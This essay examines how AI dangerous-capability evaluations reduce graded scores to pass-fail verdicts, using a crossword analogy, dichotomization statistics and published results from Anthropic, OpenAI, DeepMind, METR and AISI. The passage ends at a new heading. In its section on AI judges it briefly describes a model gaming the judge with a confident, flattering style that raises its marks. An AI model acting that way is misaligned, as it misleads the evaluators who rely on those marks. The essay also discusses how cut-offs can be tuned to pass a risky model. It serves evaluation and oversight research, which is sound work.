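# Pass-Fail Thresholds and Graded Capability Scores as Evidence of AI Risk

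## How a test result becomes a statement about risk

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or launching a cyberattack on a power grid. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and sometimes during development. Each test yields a score on its own scale, such as the share of tasks the model completed or how much better people did with its help. Companies often give the public a simpler verdict on whether the model has crossed a threshold.

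On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Less than four weeks earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had written only that it could not rule out such capabilities. Both statements were based on evaluations, but neither includes a score.

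### A crossword competition

The steps from score to verdict are easier to follow where nothing terrible is at stake. Suppose that a newspaper prints a cryptic crossword every Saturday and draws one prize-winner from the correct entries. The editor worries that a new AI model will let people who have never solved a clue send in perfect grids. She takes a hundred clues from old puzzles and puts them to the model. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

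Each clue gives one outcome, right or wrong. She still has choices to make, such as whether to count a right answer with a nonsensical explanation. The model may also solve a clue on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has seen success vary widely between runs of the same task, even with the randomness setting at zero.

The outcomes add up to a score of 54 out of 100. Another hundred clues would probably have given a slightly different score, and a confidence interval is a range around the score that accounts for this variation. If the editor repeated her whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate on clues of this kind. For 54 out of 100, the interval runs from about 44% to 63%. It accounts only for chance variation in which clues were chosen,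 so it would be just as narrow if half the clues were misprinted and the score was therefore worthless.

Before the test, the editor set a cut-off of 60. The model scored less, so it did not pass. She fears a model that lets a novice complete the prize crossword often enough to matter, and that description, in words, is her capability threshold. The test of single clues is a proxy for it. To conclude from a score below 60 that the model has not crossed the threshold, she needs to know how well clue scores predict whether a model can give a novice that much help.

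A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. Suppose an evaluator has tested older models, and those that could complete whole grids scored below 60 in one test out of ten, while those that could not scored below 60 in eight out of ten. The likelihood ratio of a score below 60 is then 0.1 divided by 0.8, or one eighth. If she thought beforehand that the odds were even, such a score makes them one to eight, which is about an 11% chance that the model has the capability. If she began at four to one in favour, the same score leaves a chance of about 33%, but the statement that the model "has not crossed the threshold" is the same in both cases.

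A test verdict alone does not establish the risk. In a prize competition for newspaper readers, for example, the risk also depends on how many readers would cheat and whether anyone would notice. The organiser should consider both before turning to safeguards. She could then phone each winner and ask them to explain three of their answers.

### Where the thresholds come from

So far the editor's 60 has been arbitrary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a company or a regulator could derive its thresholds by starting with the harm.

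One way to set a capability threshold starts with a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone is willing to accept. Other industries have had risk thresholds for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a threshold might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The next step is to build a risk model, which sets out each step by which the AI model's capability could lead to harm in the world. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

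The crossword editor will accept one undeserved prize a year. She gets 1,000 honest correct entries a week and guesses that 100 people would cheat if they could. If the model completes a grid with probability *p*, the cheats send in 100*p* correct entries, and the chance that one of them wins the draw is 100*p* / (1,000 + 100*p*). Over 52 weeks, this gives one undeserved prize when *p* is about 0.2, so her phrase "often enough to matter" means roughly one grid in five. With ten times as many cheats, it would mean one in fifty.

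Koessler and colleagues criticize companies over that dependence on the number of cheats. They write that firms setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely this is. As a result, thresholds can be stricter than the risk warrants, and thresholds for different dangers may unintentionally correspond to quite different levels of risk. However, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

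The last step is to connect the wording of the capability threshold to a number on a test. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives "novice" actors, people with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 would give them. No automated test measures this directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests of proxies, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each one it fixes in advance an "indicative threshold", a level of performance suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The indicative threshold corresponds to the editor's 60. If her older models reached one grid in five at about 70 clues out of 100, then a cut-off of 60 also includes a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the score at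 which she acts and the score she thinks dangerous.

Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society has prepared. A test is also an imperfect proxy for capability, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two reasons. First, capability thresholds tend to be abstract. Before anyone can test whether a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a bioweapon, someone has to decide how much is meaningful and which weapons are in scope. Second, evaluators cannot ethically have an amateur try to build the weapon, so they use substitutes such as a multiple-choice exam about the process.

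### Uplift and elicitation

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest proxy. Evaluators also have experts mark a model's open-ended answers, or let the model attempt a long task with tools, such as breaking into a practice network. The proxy closest to the real concern is usually a trial with human participants that measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

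Evaluators can report uplift as a ratio or a difference, and the choice matters. If novices solve 5% of the editor's clues alone and 40% with the model, the ratio is 8 and the difference is 35 percentage points. If they go from 0.5% to 4%, the ratio is still 8, but the difference is only 3.5 points, too small to threaten her competition. Koessler and colleagues likewise ask for increases in risk to be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

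Every score also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to try to bring out a model's full ability. The model that solved 54 clues might have solved 30 if the editor had asked for bare answers, and 70 if she had given it a dictionary and a way to check the number of letters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work in which Glazunov and Brand raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps). It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in use.

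Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A high score shows that the model can do the task in the test, but a low score shows only that these evaluators did not get the model to do it with the effort they made. The DeepMind paper does not specify how much effort is enough.

### Why the verdict became the usual report

Three companies published the policies that gave these tests their official role: Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. People often call them "if-then" frameworks because their commitments take the form "if a model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place." Also in 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable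 without adequate mitigation.

An if-then commitment needs a yes-or-no answer to its condition. A company that has promised to lock up its model once the model can help a novice make a weapon must eventually announce whether the model can. A pass-fail result gives that answer and lets outsiders see whether the company did what it promised. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the tests found was acceptable.

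The companies name their levels differently. Anthropic's original policy, which the company rewrote in 2026, used AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI began with four levels, low, medium, high and critical, and in April 2025 it dropped the lower two, which had played no part in its operations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the remaining two as clear thresholds. "High" is for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards before a model's release. "Critical" is for capabilities that could open up unprecedented routes, and it requires safeguards during development too. These definitions may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was working on a new version of the framework in August 2026.

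Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) announces a further tier in certain domains, Tracked Capability Levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Adding a second threshold makes a report somewhat more fine-grained, but the report still turns a score into a category.

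Reaching a verdict also takes judgement, even when there is a cut-off. At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If no score has crossed its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. It may also ask for deeper investigation, by expert testers or in a laboratory study. It reaches its finding through what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell how much it depended on the scores rather than on judgement.

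### Two early arguments for graded measures

As early as March 2024, METR called for a "continuous and 'evenly-spaced' metric" of dangerous capability instead of a single indicator or threshold. This was one requirement in its example protocol for testing whether AI systems could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without depending on people.

METR's proposal for such a metric groups tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator averages the model's success rate over repeated runs of each task, then over the tasks in each level, and adds the seven averages to get a total *L*. The final score is a time horizon *H* = 4^*L* / 60, in hours. A model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 has a total of 3.34 and a horizon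 of about 1.7 hours. The scale is evenly spaced in that each additional point of *L* represents tasks four times as long. Because every level has the same weight regardless of how many tasks it contains, evaluators can add tasks without changing a model's expected score.

METR wanted such a scale mainly to help companies look ahead. A company could use it to forecast how the score would grow with more training, express its safety margin as a distance on the scale, and see how close it was to needing new precautions. A bare "not yet" helps with none of these. METR also warned against judging a model by whether it ever succeeds. That result can change from one run of the test to the next, which makes errors more likely and lets a company repeat the test until it gets the answer it wants.

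METR listed several weaknesses in its own proposal. Human working time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, the metric took no account of which tasks are most relevant to the danger, and METR had not shown by experiment that the metric rises smoothly with computing power. A single number can also mislead. One of METR's hypothetical profiles describes a model that fails many tasks that take a few minutes but completes a fifth of the month-long ones. Its horizon is an unremarkable 2.8 hours, and METR advised treating such a profile as a warning sign and distrusting the overall number.

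Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published a year later, devotes only one sentence to the matter. It says that evaluations ideally capture gradual improvement "rather than through a binary pass-fail approach", for example by defining milestones within a long task. The editor would follow this advice if she recorded how much of each grid the model filled in, so that a model stuck at three quarters looked different from one that could not start. One sentence qualified by "ideally" is weak support for changing how results are reported, but it is better evidence that people inside a company with a threshold-based framework saw the appeal of finer measurement.

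### Reporting and deciding

Both documents keep thresholds. The DeepMind paper describes, as present practice, a pass condition on a set of evaluations, set far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare safeguards. METR's protocol adjusts the graded score to account for further training or better elicitation, then compares the adjusted score with thresholds to determine which precautions are necessary. It proposes a provisional threshold at a horizon of one hour, below which METR thought a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% unlikely. If a company's case depends on being 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, but the interval around the model's score includes the threshold, the company should run more tests or treat the model as above it.

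In each case the measurement is graded and the action has a trigger. This is possible because reporting a result and deciding what to do about it are separate acts. Many decisions have only two options, since a company either releases a model this week or does not. Some are less stark. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or run further tests. A report doesn't have to reduce the result to two values. The editor must decide whether to ring her winners, but she can still tell other newspapers that the model solved 54 clues out of 100, that the interval runs from 44% to 63%, and that her cut-off was 60. A rival with a much larger prize could then set his cut-off at 40 and act differently on the same evidence. He could not do this if she had reported only that the model failed.

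## What is lost when a score is reduced to pass or fail

The editor herself is worse off if she keeps only the verdict, because in six months she will test the model's successor and want to know whether it is better. Dichotomizing a score, which means replacing it with one of two categories, discards part of what the test measured. Statisticians have calculated how much is lost, often for medicine, where doctors turn measurements such as blood pressure into labels such as "hypertensive".

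### How much information survives

Suppose the editor moves from single clues to whole puzzles and records the percentage of squares the model fills correctly in each. Assume the percentages follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and that she knows its standard deviation, a measure of spread (about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the mean). She can estimate the mean by averaging the percentages, or she can record only whether each puzzle reached a cut-off and infer the mean from the share that did.

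Working back from the share gives a less precise estimate, and the loss depends on where the cut-off lies. Let *z* be its distance from the mean in standard deviations, φ(*z*) the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(*z*) the area under the curve to the left of it. If the mean rises by a small amount *d*, also in standard deviations, the share of puzzles that pass rises by about φ(*z*)*d*. With *n* puzzles, chance alone gives that share a variance of Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))/*n*, and dividing by φ(*z*)² converts this into the variance of her estimate of the mean. Had she averaged the percentages, the variance would have been 1/*n*. The smaller variance divided by the larger is the share of the information about the mean that survives:

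φ(*z*)² / [Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))]

With the cut-off exactly at the mean, the share of information kept is 2/π, or about 64%. It falls to 44% with the cut-off one standard deviation away and to 13% at two. Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang, in *Consequences of Dichotomization* (2009), report that even in the best case it takes 158 dichotomized observations to match 100 continuous ones. At two standard deviations, the editor would need about 763 puzzles marked pass or fail to learn as much as from 100 percentage scores.

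Altman and Royston (2006) give a similar figure in the medical literature. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, they compare splitting a variable at the median to throwing away a third of the data. For two related measures, Cohen's *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) puts the loss at 38% of the cases when one is split at the mean and 60% when both are. An evaluator would lose the larger share if she studied how well clue scores predict whole-grid scores but recorded both as pass or fail.

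A cut-off set well above what present models can do, so as to catch a future one, makes progress towards it hard to see. Suppose the cut-off is two standard deviations above the old model's mean score, and the new model's mean is half a standard deviation higher than the old one's. The share of puzzles that pass rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. With 50 puzzles for each model, we would expect about one pass from the old model and three from the new, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models' average scores on the same puzzles would differ by two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

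All these figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, but real evaluation scores may cluster at zero or at full marks. The formula is a guide to the size of the loss, which could be larger or smaller in a particular test.

Dividing scores at a cut-off loses more than precision. Altman and Royston point out that it makes two nearly identical people on either side look very different, while people far apart on the same side look identical. It also hides the shape of a relationship. If models hardly ever complete a grid until they can solve 65 clues in a hundred, and improve steeply after that, a comparison of models above and below 60 would not show this pattern. In one of Altman and Royston's examples, researchers predicted the course of a chronic liver disease partly from patients' bilirubin, a pigment in the blood. Their model explained 31% more of the variability when they kept the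 bilirubin measurement than when they split it at the median.

### What three to five grades recover

A score can also be reduced to several grades, which keep more information than pass or fail. Cox (1957) posed the general problem of how to sort observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and made recommendations for normally distributed measures. Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal binning of continuous traits*, study this problem in dairy cattle, whose build breeders commonly grade from 1 to 9. They replace each value with its group's average and calculate the share of the original variance that remains. For two groups, this calculation reduces to the formula above. With the best boundaries, three groups keep 81% of the variance, four keep 88% and five keep 92%.

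Going from two grades to three recovers nearly half of the variance that a pass-or-fail result loses, and each further grade adds less. The placement of the boundaries matters as much as the number of grades. The best three-way split of a bell curve puts about 27% of the values in each outer grade and 46% in the middle. If an evaluator instead sets the boundaries three standard deviations either side of the mean, almost all values fall in the middle grade and only 3% of the variance remains, far less than with a single pass mark at the mean. If a company's models all receive the same grade, the other grades add little information about them.

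Some statisticians object to grades as well. *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea* (Gelman, 2015) contains McClelland's reply to Gelman's suggestion of dividing a measure into three. McClelland's most serious objection is that when an analysis uses several measures to predict an outcome, cutting each into two or three groups changes how strongly they correlate with one another. This biases the estimates, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. Altman and Royston, however, say that the loss with four or five groups can be quite small, though the analysis becomes more complicated, and they still prefer to keep the measurement whole. This suggests that a safety report can use a few well-placed grades as a summary, provided that it also makes the scores available to anyone who wants to combine them.

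### A score of 59 and a score of 61

The loss formula applies to many observations, but someone reading a safety report usually has one result for one model and wants to know how likely the model is to have the capability.

Suppose the editor has now tested many older models on her hundred clues. Those that could give a novice enough help to matter scored 70 on average, and those that could not scored 50. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Her cut-off is still 60, and before testing a new model she thinks there is a 10% chance that it has the capability.

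A capable model has an 84% chance of scoring at least 60, and an incapable one has a 16% chance. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 5.3, which raises her probability that the model is capable from 10% to 37%. A fail lowers it to 2%. If she uses the score itself, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is the height of the capable models' curve at *x* divided by the height of the incapable models' curve there. This equals e^((*x* − 60)/5).

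| What she learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 40 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| "Fail" | 0.19 | 2% |
| Score of 59 | 0.82 | 8% |
| Score of 61 | 1.2 | 12% |
| "Pass" | 5.3 | 37% |
| Score of 80 | 55 | 86% |

Scores of 59 and 61 are almost the same evidence, and neither should move her estimate far from where it started. But if she sees only whether each score passed or failed, her estimate becomes 2% for the 59 and 37% for the 61. She also can't tell a 61 from an 80, although those scores are very different evidence.

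The 37% is the correct average over all the models that pass, and it is the best estimate for someone who knows only that a model passed. But few of those models have a chance of the capability close to 37%. With these figures, 43% of passing models score between 60 and 65, and among them the chance is only about 15%. A reader who is told only "pass" will usually overestimate the risk from a model just above the threshold and underestimate the risk from one far above it.

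The editor does need to know more to interpret an exact score than a verdict. For a verdict, she needs only the share of capable models that reach 60 and the share of incapable ones that do. For a score of 80, she needs to know how often each group scores 80, and she may have seen hardly any models that high. If incapable models occasionally score very high, perhaps because the clues have leaked into their training data, the 86% is too high. She has less reason to doubt the figures for 59 and 61, where the two groups overlap and she has plenty of models to go by.

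### Two cuts on one task

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the testing report published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes a case in which the evaluators twice reduced results to pass or fail. In the task, which came from METR, the model receives a file with many near-duplicate lines and has to write an efficient program that removes them. The program gets an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that were near-duplicates with the share of all near-duplicates that the program found.

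Anthropic counted a trial as a success if its F1 score was at least 80%. It then set a second cut-off at a success rate of 20%. This was a rule-out cut-off, a score below which evaluators consider a capability absent, in this case the ability to do software engineering tasks of two to eight hours.

Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%, with a median F1 of 76.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29, or 28%, with a median of 74.9%. Anthropic recorded both models as above the threshold.

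The first cut counts a score of 79% as a failure and 81% as a success. Suppose one model scores 79% every time, and another scores 81% in a quarter of its trials and 10% in the rest. The first model never succeeds, so it falls below the line, while the second is above it, although most people would rather use the first. A few points of F1 can also change the success rate a lot. Opus 4's median shows that if every trial had scored four points higher, at least half would have succeeded instead of a third. If the F1 scores followed a bell curve, then by the loss formula Opus 4's 46 pass-or-fail results would be about as informative as 27 trials with F1 scores, and Sonnet 4's 29 about as informative as 16.

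After the second cut, readers can't see how few trials there were. The 95% interval for Sonnet 4's success rate runs from about 15% to 46%, which includes the 20% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would have about a one in five chance of succeeding in at least eight of 29 trials. For Opus 4 the interval runs from about 21% to 47%, just above the threshold, though a more conservative method would put the lower end just below 20%. It is therefore fairly safe to describe Opus 4 as "above threshold", but doubtful whether Sonnet 4 should be described that way.

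The doubt does no harm for Anthropic's purpose, because an evaluator cannot rule out a capability when the interval reaches well past the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning that its models had become too capable for it, and that it was no longer valid for ruling anything out. The opposite result would have been more troubling. With three fewer successes, Sonnet 4 would have had a rate of 17%, and the capability would have counted as absent under the rule, even though the interval ran from 8% to 35%.

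Anyone can do these calculations because Anthropic published the number of trials, the number of successes and the medians. A reader who saw only the two pass-fail results would have thought the models were equally capable.

### What counts as crossing

Cut-offs also differ in what it takes to cross them. Here are some of the cut-offs that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Result |
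|---|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicate lines | 20% of trials with an F1 of at least 80% | 33% | Above |
| Hard software problems | More than half of 42 problems, averaged over ten runs | 16.6 problems | Below |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average score of experts | Higher than the experts | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 questions | 17 questions | Below |
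| Speeding up the training of a small language model | Average speedup of 4×, the expert solution's | 2.99× | Below |
| Suite of AI research tasks | Weighted average of 0.6 | 0.355 | Below |

A model rated "above" the threshold in virology and "below" it in bioweapons knowledge is not necessarily stronger in virology, because the two thresholds are set differently. The virology threshold requires a model to match an average expert, who answers fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, while the bioweapons threshold requires it to do at least as well as experts on four out of five questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already passed the virology threshold, so a pass-or-fail result on that test could no longer distinguish one new model from another.

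The first two rows are proxies for the same ability, software engineering at the scale of hours, yet the model passes one and fails the other. The verdicts alone seem contradictory, but a reader with the scores can see that the model is somewhat above an undemanding threshold and somewhat below a demanding one.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which runs go into the score. In the training-speed test, the best runs of both new models beat the expert's fourfold speedup, but their averages stayed well below it. Anthropic's rule used the average. A rule that used the best run would have put both models over the threshold with the same results.

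The company acknowledged some of the weaknesses. It said the bioweapons questions could not be scored reliably because people marked them by hand. Both new models outperformed the experts on 17 of those questions, while two earlier Claude models did so on 18, but that difference is not evidence of a decline. The company also called the boundary between weak and strong performance on the suite of research tasks subjective, though it had committed to a threshold of 0.6 beforehand.

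### Choosing the line after seeing the scores

That prior commitment matters because a threshold chosen after seeing the results is not a fair test of them. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes how cancer researchers chose "optimal" cut-offs in this way. A researcher measures a substance in patients' tumours, tries each observed value as a cut-off, compares the survival of patients above and below it, and keeps the cut-off with the lowest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real link). She may have tried dozens of cut-offs, but she reports the best as though it were the only one. Altman and Royston warn that this runs a high risk of a spurious finding, exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

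*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026), a paper on brain tumours, shows the effect in real data. It found no link between a gene's activity and patients' survival when the measurements were analysed without a cut-off. A program then searched for the best cut-off. In one set of 104 patients, those above the cut-off had 1.8 times the hazard of those below it, with a p-value of 0.0041, which most journals would treat as strong evidence. Correcting for the search raised the p-value to 0.094. In another set of patients, the best cut-off made high activity look protective.

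Cancer researchers who do this are usually hoping for a positive result. A company that wants to release a model has the opposite interest, and would be tempted by a line just above its model's score. It can get one by choosing whether to count the best run or the average, which version of a test to use, or whether to set the line at 50% or 60% of the problems. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of falling below the line under each of five defensible rules. If the rules were independent, the chance that it falls below the line under at least one of them would be 67%. Rules applied to the same model would tend to agree, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 20%.

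The remedy given in *Categorising continuous variables* (Altman, 1991) is to fix the groups without looking at the data. OpenAI does this when it sets its indicative thresholds in advance. Medical researchers also have a reporting standard for studies of tumour markers, the REMARK checklist, which is explained item by item in *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (Altman, McShane and colleagues, 2012). Under this standard, authors should make clear how they handled the marker's values and, where relevant, how they chose any cut-off. An AI company could add one sentence to each result saying when and why it chose the cut-off. Publishing the score also helps, because anyone who suspects that the cut-off has moved can then apply a different one.

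### When an AI judge does the marking

In the cases so far, someone had a graded score and discarded it, but some evaluations never record one. When there are thousands of long answers, another language model may mark them against a list of criteria, choosing "met" or "not met" for each criterion.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) examines what is lost when a judge reports only pass or fail. It covers judges whose marks serve as the reward in model training, but capability tests can use the same marking scheme. Cole treats each verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a cut-off. Suppose three answers have hidden scores of 50, 58 and 64, and the cut-off is 60. If the answers change so that each score lies one and a half times as far from the cut-off, the scores become 45, 57 and 66, but the first two answers still fail and the third still passes. If the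 judge had a middle grade of "partly met" that began at 48, the first answer would have dropped out of it.

Cole proves that, if the hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution, a stretch of this kind cannot be detected from pass-fail verdicts, even from a record of how often the criteria agree. Adding a third grade makes it detectable, as long as both boundaries stay fixed. To check this on real output, Cole trained a small language model on mathematics and science problems while a larger one judged its answers on seven criteria. Cole then stretched each criterion in turn for each subject, which gave 14 cases. None of them could be detected from the pass-fail verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have caught each of them at least 96.5% of the time.

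Those detection rates are upper limits, because the test was given both distributions exactly, and an evaluator would have to estimate them. Cole also constructed the stretches. Four searches of answers that models had produced found no change that pass-fail marking would miss entirely. There was only one judge, nobody compared its marks with those of people, and on a third set of problems, about health, the statistical model fitted worse than one that assumed no change. The mathematics is a sound reason to keep a middle grade, but it is still unclear how often a pass-fail judge misses something that matters.

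Using more grades does not help when a model learns a confident, flattering style that raises its marks on every criterion in proportion, because the judge gives it the same grades as a model that has improved. Cole constructed two hypothetical models with the same full table of grades but true accuracies about 18 percentage points apart. Even a continuous score would not separate them, so an evaluator would have to check the answers against something other than the judge. Cole recommends using at least three grades along with such checks.

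### When a verdict costs little

Some outcomes have only two values. A program either breaks into the practice network or does not, so "pass" replaces no score, although a task with many steps may still have partial progress worth recording. The share of attempts that succeed is itself a graded score, and a company discards information only if it replaces "15 successes in 46 attempts" with "above threshold".

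A verdict is also enough when every plausible score leads to the same decision. If the editor's model solves 20 clues out of 100, and she would ring her winners only if the chance that it has the capability were above 5%, she loses nothing of practical use by writing "fail". A verdict is also enough if capable and incapable models score so differently that hardly any fall in between. Altman and Royston caution that there is generally no good reason to assume two natural groups like this, and an evaluator who believes in them should be able to show the gap in her data.

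*Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, a survey of how medical researchers group their measurements, notes that keeping the full scale is usually the most efficient choice if the statistical model fits. If the model fits badly, a few extreme values can distort an average but barely change the number of passes. An evaluator who does not know how to interpret an odd-looking set of scores might sensibly base her analysis on the number of passes and print the scores next to it.

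The hardest case is a score withheld for security reasons. Anthropic withholds some of its cut-offs and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it considers them sensitive, and gives the complete assessment to its outside testing partners. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, because a detailed account of which steps a model can complete would help someone trying to build such a weapon. A success rate and the number of trials reveal much less, and if a company withholds even the rate, the public has to take its verdict on trust.

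## Reporting a graded score with its uncertainty

A published success rate means little without context, because "33%" could come from three attempts or three thousand, with good tools or with none. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models, reports a fuller result in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite and the model gets 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) for each task. The estimate includes a scale, the model's resources and a comparison with people, and a chart shows the uncertainty. Each of these involves a choice that can change what readers conclude.

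### Success rates and repeated attempts

The simplest scale is the share of attempts that succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes this from the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. If a model breaks into a network in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 83%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.2%. The 83% matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% matters more if a single failure would raise the alarm.

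An average score over many tasks is not enough to work out how many tasks a model would solve with repeated attempts. A model that averages 50% may solve every task half the time, and five attempts at each task would then solve 97% of them. It may instead always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, so that more attempts would not raise its score. If an evaluator publishes the success rate for each task, readers can tell which case applies.

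### Partial credit and apparent jumps

Take a long task with 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, in which a run ends at the first failure.

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |

The model improves steadily at the individual steps, but someone who recorded only completed runs would see it go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than half the time. Giving partial credit for each completed step shows the improvement earlier.

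AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished in 6 of 10. The completion rate rose from zero to 30% and then 60%, but the average step count had already shown that Opus 4.6 could get halfway through the attack.

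If every step were equally hard, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs, and one averaging 22 would finish about 46%, but both models finished fewer. With so few runs, this could be chance, but it would also happen if some steps were much harder than others and many runs stopped at the same one. It therefore helps to publish where runs stopped as well as the average. On AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing sections, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

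Partial credit can also overstate what a model can do. A model that completes sixteen steps, half the total, has not necessarily done half the work and may have caused none of the damage, so the report should keep the completion rate next to the average.

Researchers have had a related dispute over whether some abilities really appear suddenly once models are large enough, as they seem to, which many call "emergence". Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing measures create the appearance of these jumps, and that the curves are smooth under continuous measures. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, agree that all-or-nothing measures can create false jumps, but they found some jumps that remain when those measures aren't used.

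Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, varying the random seed that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced the right-or-wrong score with a continuous one, based on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct digit. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, although the result for a single series of models could jump.

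A second experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers reset its last layers with 80 different seeds and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score for random guessing. As in the first experiment, the clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. A model three times the size consistently scored around 25% or higher.

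These models were small or partly reset, and the second jump came largely from learning the answer format, so the experiments do not show that the ability to attack networks develops in the same way. They still weaken the claim that a continuous score will always give warning. A company that trains only one model at each size cannot see that the chance of success has been rising, and its next model may be the first to score in the upper cluster.

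### Time horizons and latent ability

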